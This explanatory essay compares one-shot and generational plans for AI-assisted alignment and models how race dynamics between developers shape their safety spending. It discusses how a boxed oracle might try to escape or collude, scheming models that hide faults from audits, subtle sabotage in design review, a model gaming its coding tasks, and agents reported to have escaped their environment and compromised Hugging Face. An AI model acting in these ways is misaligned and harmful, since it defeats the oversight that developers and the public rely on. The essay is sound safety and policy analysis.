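# Competitive pressure on one-shot and generational plans for AI-assisted alignment

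## What are one-shot and generational plans for AI-assisted alignment?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which now write software, operate computers and carry out research projects. AI-assisted alignment uses AI systems to do part of this work, and proposals for it take two broad forms. Under a one-shot plan, a developer keeps a capable AI contained for one long period, has it design a safe successor, and then hands further development to that successor. Under a generational plan, each model a developer releases helps align the next. Either plan takes time and money, and a developer that spends them on safety may fall behind a rival that does not.

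Alignment is hard mainly because developers can reward good behaviour only in the situations they think to include in training, and rely on the model to generalise to others. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on high-level principles when its objectives conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Pachocki's discussion of the long term concerns value alignment.

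### Why developers want AI to help

Few people do alignment research, and their time is limited. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that even on common failures such as deception and sycophancy "progress is still bottlenecked by human researcher time". Pachocki adds that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

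AI agents are taking over the research that makes models more capable. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, people still had to step in at least once during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to Fortune (2026). But if agents speed up capability research while alignment research stays at human speed, alignment falls behind.

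This is why there is interest in automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. How much they could speed up research depends on how much of the work people still do. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Automating 90% of the work makes the job 10 times faster, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI in 2023, spoke of automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week. Even one thousand years a week is a speed-up of 52,000 times, which would require automating about 99.998% of the work. In a more modest case, an AI writes a paper that would have taken a person 100 hours, a person spends one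 hour judging it, and research goes about 100 times faster. The pace of research is then limited by human checking, which happens at very different times in the two plans.

Using AI for alignment research can be circular, because a developer would like the AI to be aligned before relying on its research, but wants that research in order to align the AI. A one-shot plan avoids this problem by having the developer use an AI it does not trust and limit what that AI can do. A generational plan starts with a model weak enough for people to align with existing methods, then moves to stronger models in small steps.

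### A one-shot plan, step by step

The one-shot plan grew out of writing on oracle AI, meaning an AI that can only answer questions and cannot act in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that newcomers kept reinventing the idea, believing that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals. He replied that a system must aim at something to decide what to learn and how to think, so giving good answers already requires powerful goal-directed search. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the idea more fully. It analyses various methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable challenges even in such a narrow design.

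Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses oracles alongside "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which act on their own. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, relays the suggestion that someone who wants to confine a genie tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. This is close to a one-shot plan, in which the blueprint is for a safer AI.

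The developer first builds an AI capable of the design work and confines it. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a proposal from 2022, lists the usual precautions. Operators run the AI on machines with no outside connection and block stray radio signals. They restart it often from the original trained model so that it cannot accumulate knowledge about the person questioning it. They also tell it as little as possible about themselves and limit the length of its answers.

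The next step, questioning the AI, is dangerous even if the box is perfect, because the answers leave the box. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle earns its highest reward by escaping and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They describe two designs that should still be safe.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, a random "erasure" occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system later scores the hidden answer against the actual outcome and gives the oracle its reward. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives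 the highest average score to an honest estimate. People never see the answers that are rewarded, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on the predictions that nobody saw, but some error remained on published predictions because publication changed the profits.

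Their low-bandwidth oracle is simpler. It picks from a list of answers short enough (in the extreme case, "yes" and "no") that the developer can be confident none would lead to an escape.

Neither kind of oracle is well suited to designing a whole AI. The counterfactual oracle needs a question whose answer a machine can score by itself, and a machine can hardly score the safety of a system that does not yet exist. A low-bandwidth oracle limited to five bits can give only 32 different answers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that splitting a longer answer between two oracles may let them collude, each supplying a half that is harmless alone. *An AI-in-a-box success model* recommends that people make the long-term plan themselves and ask the AI only technical questions whose answers they can test quickly. It gives "how can we create an aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example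 of a bad question. A one-shot plan that followed this advice would consist of a great many narrow questions, and people would assemble the design from the answers.

That is one reason to expect a long closed design period, the months or years in which the developer keeps its AI contained and unsold while people use its help to design and check the successor. The exact length is an open question. During this period, reviewers can test parts of the design on smaller models and search for hidden flaws, but they cannot observe the successor because it does not exist yet.

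Finally, the developer builds the successor, once, and hands over. Handoff is the point after which AI systems, instead of people, do the work that keeps further AI development safe. Pistillo and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the gradual process in which companies delegate decisions and research to AI agents, starting with carrying out the research, then reviewing it, and finally making decisions such as whether to deploy a model. They consider the process complete when no human remains in the loop.

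### A generational plan, step by step

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give the clearest sketch of the generational cycle, although they wrote it to criticise the cycle. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

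For the chain to work, Agent 0 must not be scheming, because every later step relies on its evidence. The capability gap between successive agents must also stay small enough that Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. People do a smaller share of the work over time. Early on, agents run experiments and generate tests, while people choose the directions and weigh the evidence. Later, agents invent new methods and draft the assessments, and people judge the results, much as a funding body judges the results of a grant.

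In a commercial developer's version of the cycle, the company trains model N, tests it and sells it. Customers' payments help fund model N+1, and their use of model N reveals faults that testing missed. Meanwhile, model N works on its successor inside the company. A small example already exists in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against an audit that covered ten kinds of failure.

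In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman describes what a developer might do to align a single generation of AI. The developer starts with a pretrained model and fine-tunes it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points, it audits the model with many largely independent methods, some of which examine the model's internal workings and others its behaviour under provocation. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable. Once the warning signs stop, the developer releases the model and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears in use, researchers return to diagnosis. Bowman gives a modest example from Claude 3.7, in which tests on partly trained versions found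 the model gaming its coding tasks, and changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed the problem.

The plan assumes competitive pressure. Bowman would prefer a thorough science of alignment, but thinks it could take many years and that developers in a competitive, little-regulated industry cannot count on having that long. The plan is explicitly limited to systems about as capable as human experts. Above that level, Bowman expects both the audits and the usual training methods to start failing, and hopes that well-aligned automated researchers from the earlier stage will help find replacements.

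OpenAI's plans have moved between the two forms. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team with a four-year deadline, and AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the idea as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. Although that sounds like one decisive step, Leike described an iterative process in the interview, in which the system would work out "how to better align the next iteration of itself". By September 2026, according to Pachocki, OpenAI aimed to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment in repeated rounds, with people still involved. Pachocki also observes that OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment have been closely tied to general progress. For instance, the company could monitor a model's written reasoning only once it had models that reasoned in writing.

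### One-time and iterated hand-offs

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gives the clearest published version of the contrast. Bowkis and colleagues list his 2025 plan among the inspirations for their own. In Clymer's one-time hand off, developers build an AI system that completes the whole task of creating safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an iterated hand off, they build a system that makes a more capable successor and hands the responsibility to it. A third strategy is to build an AI adviser and ask it whether people should trust it with either job.

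Clymer's distinction between one-time and iterated hand offs differs from the one between one-shot and generational plans in two ways. First, an iterated hand off need not involve commercial releases. A company could develop five generations of AI in its own data centres without selling any of them, and would then lack the revenue and outside scrutiny that a generational plan draws on. Second, Clymer's one-time hand off happens before the main design work, because people entrust that work to the AI. In a one-shot plan, people keep control of the contained AI throughout the closed design period and give up control only when the successor is running.

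| | One-shot plan | Generational plan |
|---|---|---|
| When safety work happens | Nearly all of it in the closed design period, before the single build | Before and after every release |
| Who pays | Investors, a government or the developer's other products, since the contained AI earns nothing | Largely the customers of the current model, with investors covering any gap |
| When people can check the results | Piece by piece during the design period; as a whole only when the successor runs | At each release, on a working model |
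| What remains after an interruption | Research findings, part of a design, and a contained AI that nobody has cleared for use | The current model with its safeguards, and the methods developed so far |

The third row needs a qualification. A release shows how a model behaves in ordinary use, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI would do serious harm by putting it in a position to do so. Even a generational plan therefore depends on indirect evidence for the cases that matter most.

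Real plans mix one-shot and generational approaches. Pistillo and colleagues note that the most capable agents now work inside the companies that built them, so a developer that releases models frequently still has short closed periods when its best model brings in no revenue from customers. Handoff can also be piecemeal. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes developers who trust AIs fully on some tasks while people keep control of others, such as strategic choices, until later AIs can take them over.

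### Lead time and safety tax

How much room a developer has for either plan depends largely on its lead time and the safety tax. Lead time is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival. The safety tax is the extra time, money or computing power needed to build a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and both companies otherwise move at the same speed. If safety adds four months to its work, it still finishes first, but if safety adds nine, the rival finishes three months earlier, perhaps with no safeguards.

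For the period after handoff, Redwood Research defines the tax more narrowly, as the ratio of the research effort needed to keep successive AIs trustworthy and competent to the effort needed to make them more capable. The ratio might be negligible, or it might be ten to one. At ten to one, a fixed workforce would need eleven months to make an advance that would otherwise take one. Redwood Research argues that such a tax ultimately amounts to a need for lead time ("3 months" is its illustration), and that the AIs in charge might regain some of that time, for example by helping rivals to coordinate.

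A one-shot plan concentrates the extra work that alignment requires in the closed design period, so the developer needs most of its lead time at once. A generational plan spreads this work over many releases, and the developer has to find time for it again before each one.

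## How does a race change what a developer spends on safety?

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety. How much it is willing to use depends on whether its rivals would then cut their own precautions to overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, and other researchers have since extended the model.

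### The basic model

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

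A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever the winner is. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the degree to which a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second could have a high *e* for purely commercial reasons, without any hostility toward its rivals.

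Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team has to drop its own safety just below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

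*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader's safety can be at most *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team's safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain safety of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The leader cannot go higher. If it tried 0.6, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, and would do better than the expected payoff of 0.3 from staying behind.

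The formula does not include absolute capability, so two very skilled teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all. A leader that chooses *D*/*e* also has no spare margin, because the second team can get ahead by setting its safety level slightly below its equilibrium choice.

### The number of rivals and what they know

To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. They consider three cases: teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

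| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all of these cases, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. When everyone's capability is public, extra teams add danger because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others. In that case, with *μ* = 10 and enmity 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

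The more surprising result is that information does harm. Teams that discover they are close have a strong reason to skimp, and the race is always safest when nobody knows anything. (Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on *μ* and on enmity.)

This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a team with a lower score still has some chance. They find that public information is then safer than private information, unless small leads come close to deciding the race. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and this usually outweighs the harm from teams that learn they are close. Whether AI developers should hide their progress from each other therefore depends on how much a small lead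 improves the chance of winning.

### When cheaper safety buys speed

When safety work shrinks a developer's lead, reducing the delay it causes often improves safety, but the developer can use some of the time saved to move faster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that must decide whether to deploy a new technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the states are holding back the most dangerous version because of its risk, making it safer may persuade them to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, can shrink or even reverse the benefit of the safety improvement. If the states already use the most dangerous version, better safety lowers the risk.

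In their model, a closer race can also be safer. A laggard that is far behind, or cares little about losing, waits until it has caught up. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win will gamble on a technology it does not understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a smaller gap always means less safety.

There is a little experimental evidence on laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just made one. These findings are exploratory, and the results did not support the hypotheses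 the researchers had registered in advance about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. Unsafe moves also endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone.

Gan (2026) quantifies the offset in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which three labs each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of winning the market, but counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. In the baseline, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an input to the model, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

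Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. Instead they raise their research share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, the labs lose between 26% and 34% of the gain by going faster. Requiring every lab to spend more on safety has a similar effect. When Gan raises the safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs put everything that remains into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe still falls to about 54%. In this model, more productive or larger safety efforts are worth having, but they reduce the risk less than they would if the labs' speed stayed fixed.

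The effect of extra resources is less predictable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that cheaper computing power helps safety or harms it depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses above a critical number of firms. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect developing it to do them more harm than good. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives the reason: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so each firm may as well try to win.

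### What repeated play adds

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch and respond to each other for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research, rises at a constant speed *g*, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

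The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, staying level with the threshold so that safety work keeps up. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold, and there are three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing breaks down, because either firm would do better by racing.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
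- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can sustain itself and permanent racing cannot.

With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half of top speed. At nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. Because a firm that keeps pace with fast safety research gives up little growth, faster safety research encourages restraint here, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

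Between the boundaries, two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race from then on if either breaks away. This threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, and let rivals see only deployed models. A firm can use a long delay to build a large lead before its rival reacts. In roughly the same middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

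### Spending a lead in one piece or in parts

Armstrong and colleagues did not have one-shot or generational plans in mind, but their model extends to both with a few more assumptions.

A one-shot plan is close to the original model, with the safe successor as the only finish line. Enmity is probably high, because the losers may get no second chance. The developer also has to judge its lead early. If a rival closes half the gap during the closed design period, the level of safety the developer can maintain while staying ahead also halves, unless its lead was more than large enough for full safety. The developer then has to cut checks on an unfinished design.

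Under a generational plan, there is a smaller race at every release. Let *x* be the part of its lead that a developer spends on extra safety at one release, and *r* the part it wins back before the next. Then

lead at the next release = *D* − *x* + *r*.

Over many releases, the developer can spend its original lead plus everything it wins back. If *r* is zero, it only divides its original lead among the releases. Releasing many models may also lower enmity, because a developer that comes second with one model can try again with the next and so has less at stake in each release. By the formula *D*/*e*, lower enmity means more safety for the same lead.

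A developer could win back some of its lead through the benefits of early deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several. Users supply data that improve the next model, and customers who have built their work around one company's AI find it costly to switch. Both benefits require a product on sale. A lab with better internal models can also develop the next one faster. A one-shot developer might get some of this last benefit from its contained AI, though containment would limit how it could use that AI.

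But *r* could be small or negative. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm can wait and learn from its rival's release whether a similar technology is safe, so a release may also help rivals. The rewards of being first also tempt firms to release before they have finished testing, so a developer that releases early to regain its lead may sacrifice the safety it wanted the lead for.

The case for spending the lead in parts depends on three assumptions, the most important of which is that early failures do limited damage. In the original model, any failure is a disaster, and a developer that made ten releases, each with a safety of 0.9, would avoid disaster only about 35% of the time. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. That seems reasonable for a model that writes faulty code, but much less so for one that can copy itself elsewhere.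 If even the first release could cause irreversible harm, the one-shot plan looks better because it runs the risk once. If the danger is concentrated in the last few models, a generational developer must still have some lead when it reaches them.

The plan also depends on safety work carrying over from one model to the next. If each model needs new methods, the developer must spend again on protection it expected the earlier work to provide.

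The third assumption is about what rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a closed design period is a very long delay before deployment. Rivals could not easily tell whether the developer was using its contained AI to design a safe successor or to build a decisive lead, and might race in case it was building a lead. Regular releases give rivals something to observe, but this is only a partial advantage because developers that sell products also use unreleased models internally.

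How much lead developers actually have is a separate, empirical question.

### Does competition reward alignment?

All of these models treat safety as a drain on the developer's time or resources. Customers complicate this, because they want AI that follows instructions and does not lie about its work.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) argues that pressure to release better models has given companies a strong reason to build better alignment tools. The main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to bring out deception, sabotage and other faults. A separate model then scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Rinehart reports progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

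This shows that alignment can improve during a race, but it is weaker evidence that the race caused the improvement. xAI sells to the same market as the other three, so competition alone cannot explain why its results differed. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed Petri as "an alignment metric to hill-climb on". However, a company that trains its models towards a score may improve the score more than the behaviour. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability. Five months later, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

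*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a different mechanism, which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice and publishes its methods, and rivals copy the practice because they want the same staff. Amodei says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

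Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real", and that the strategy has a tension, because a company that leads has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. In the same essay, he proposes laws to limit the speed of AI development, so he evidently does not expect a leading company's example alone to be enough.

Whether these rewards apply to safety work depends on whether customers can see the result. If a coding agent cheats on its tests, the customer ends up with broken software and may change supplier. Fixing that fault makes the product better, so in the model it raises *c* and may not lower the developer's score overall. Work on a fault that customers cannot see still lowers the score.

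Scheming is the clearest example of a fault that customers would miss. A scheming model has every reason to serve them well until it has an opportunity to act, so a company that spent six months ruling out scheming would have a product that looked just like its rival's. Customers may even reward some faults, such as flattery. They also have less reason to care about harm to other people. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, but a customer whose own task went well would have had little reason to complain. Choi and colleagues account for such harm to others in their model by making firms liable for only part of the harm they cause.

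Competition for staff probably encourages more safety practices than competition for customers does, because researchers can judge things that customers cannot, such as how thoroughly a company audits a model before release. But researchers may not know whether the practices they are judging work. Rivals also seem more likely to copy a practice that delays them by a week than one that uses up most of their lead.

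A developer following the generational plan gains more from being cautious, because it has customers throughout. The only benefit a one-shot developer can hope for is that its caution attracts researchers. Neither developer can expect customers to pay for finding out whether the AI that helps design the next system has a hidden objective, so under both plans that work uses up some of the developer's lead over its competitors.

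## Could any developer afford the closed design period that a one-shot plan needs?

During a closed design period, the developer stops improving its best AI while its rivals keep improving theirs. A developer nine months ahead has nine months before the nearest rival catches up, or six if that rival starts working one and a half times as fast. The closed period is feasible only if the design work fits into that time.

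### How much time is available?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorts the possibilities by political will, meaning how much delay and expense governments and companies would accept for safety.

| Plan | Political will it assumes | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, with a slow and controlled rise in AI capability | About 10 years |
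| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Minimal support; a small team inside the company has limited computing power | Little or none |

In a fifth case, Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan A needs an international agreement. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* discusses a scenario with this kind of agreement, a verified deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence to 2040. A company acting alone can choose only Plan C or something worse, and Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. Even Plan C involves a rapid and possibly "janky" handoff rather than a long, careful design period.

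If released models are a fair guide, a leading company's real lead is at or below the bottom of Plan C's range. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 156. Epoch AI equates a gap of 8 points with roughly four months, so Google and Anthropic were less than two months behind. The scores are uncertain by several points, so even the order is in doubt. By these scores, Google took first place on 19 February and lost it to OpenAI on 5 March.

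Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. Other estimates vary with what they measure. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an overall gap of three months in October 2025 and a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers cannot prepare for tests they have not seen.

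Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. All of the figures are under a year, so the US government could not get the one to three years in Plan B just by taking over its companies' lead. It would have to create most of that time, for instance by slowing foreign rivals.

These figures all describe released models. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. The true lead could therefore be longer or shorter than the public one, and the leading developer may have to commit to a closed design period without knowing whether a rival has an equally strong unreleased model.

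### How much time would the work take?

One reconstruction of Greenblatt's arguments, based partly on Redwood Research's essay about deferring to AIs, assumes that a rival is three months away from a software-only singularity, meaning explosive self-improvement by AI systems without new hardware. To deal with that rival, the leader has to build extremely powerful AI of its own, and doing so safely might take breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy. The reconstruction estimates that this work would take 25 to 125 years of human progress, which is 100 to 500 times the three-month lead.

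The 25 and the 125 are guesses meant to show the scale of the problem. They also cover everything the leader needs to manage a dangerous rival, so designing one safe successor might take less. Clymer sets a more modest target and thinks people need only produce an AI that is more capable than human safety researchers at the work it takes over, and at least as trustworthy. That AI can then do the harder work of making superintelligence safe.

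Clymer also argues that AI systems would have enough time for that harder work because AI labour is fast. Six months at ten times human speed is, on a naive count, five years of work. AI agents working late in the process would also have access to the systems they were trying to align, which people preparing years earlier do not.

Five years is only a fifth of the lower estimate. But Clymer's figure covers only how fast each AI works, and a developer can run many at once. The reconstruction multiplies several factors. AIs might think 50 times faster than people, a workforce of 100,000 instead of 1,000 might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock might add a factor of three. The product is between 1,500 and 3,000, well above the 500 that the higher estimate requires.

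| Speed compared with human researchers | Time for 25 years of work | Time for 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 100 times | 3 months | 15 months |
| 500 times | 18 days | 3 months |

A one-shot plan probably belongs in the top row. The reconstruction reaches a speed-up of 100 times or more only because people stop checking the AIs' work and defer to them on most questions. If people keep checking closely enough to catch a scheming AI, the guessed speed-up is about 10 times, even with methods such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. People have to check in a one-shot plan because the developer does not trust the contained AI.

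At ten times human speed, Plan C's 2 to 9 months would yield 1.7 to 7.5 years of work, well short of the lower estimate of 25. Plan B would yield 10 to 30 years, which just reaches that estimate. Plan A would yield about 100 years, enough for most of the estimated range. If these guesses are even roughly right, no company could complete the closed design period within its own lead, and a government might manage it only if the work turned out to be at the easy end.

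### Work that AI cannot hurry

The speed-ups in the table apply to a whole project, but some of the work has to happen in sequence. Researchers cannot examine a trained model until the training run ends, or choose the next experiment until they have the result of the last one. The reconstruction partly allows for this by assuming that a hundred times as many workers make research only 10 to 20 times faster.

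Amdahl's law can be extended to AI that is fast but not instant. Suppose a project contains *W* years of human work, AI does most of it *k* times faster, and a share *f* still goes at human speed. The time it takes is

*W* × [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*].

If the project would take humans 25 years, the lower estimate, and AI can speed up all of the work by a factor of 500, it takes 18 days. If 1% of the work still goes at human speed, the project takes 3.6 months, which is longer than a three-month lead. If 10% does, it takes about two and a half years.

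Before trusting an AI to take over from human researchers, Clymer wants people to have used it for several months and found it more competent and reliable than their colleagues, even under aggressive adversarial testing. A one-shot developer that wanted the same trial for its successor would need those months on top of the design work, and running more copies would not shorten the trial. Clymer also considers a full rehearsal, in which AI agents carry out a comparable long project while testers see whether the agents can sabotage it, but rejects it because it could take several years of AI labour.

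The time needed to review the design is harder to estimate. A large design contains thousands of choices between equally well-regarded components. A contained AI that always picked the one slightly easier to attack would give a good reason each time, and a reviewer looking at one choice at a time would find nothing wrong.

Clymer is fairly hopeful about this kind of review. If the AIs write up their research with the assumptions and evidence behind every claim, people can sample parts of it, raise objections, and check whether the AIs considered them. The reconstruction is more pessimistic and claims that understanding the research well enough to catch sabotage is roughly as hard as doing it. How much time a one-shot plan takes depends heavily on which view is right, because sampling might allow a 100-fold speed-up and full understanding would not. There is little evidence either way for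 work of this kind.

An overrun can also lead to another. A developer that is running late may decide to train a stronger AI to finish the job. The training uses up more of the lead, and the stronger AI is better at hiding things and needs more checking, so the developer may well be late again.

### How the period could end early

Most of the ways a closed design period could fail are familiar from other long projects with impatient backers. Some have already happened in a related form, and others are so far supported only by argument.

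The developer may never begin the closed design period. *What's the short timeline plan?* imagines an AI company that fully believes it will build artificial general intelligence by 2027 and promises to follow whatever safety plan it receives, provided the delay is no more than three months. The record so far gives no reason to think this unrealistic. No leading developer is known to have held back its best model solely to design a safe successor. Safe Superintelligence Inc., founded in 2024 to build superintelligence before selling any product, probably comes closest to committing to such a period. The lack of precedent is weak evidence, since until recently no model was capable enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

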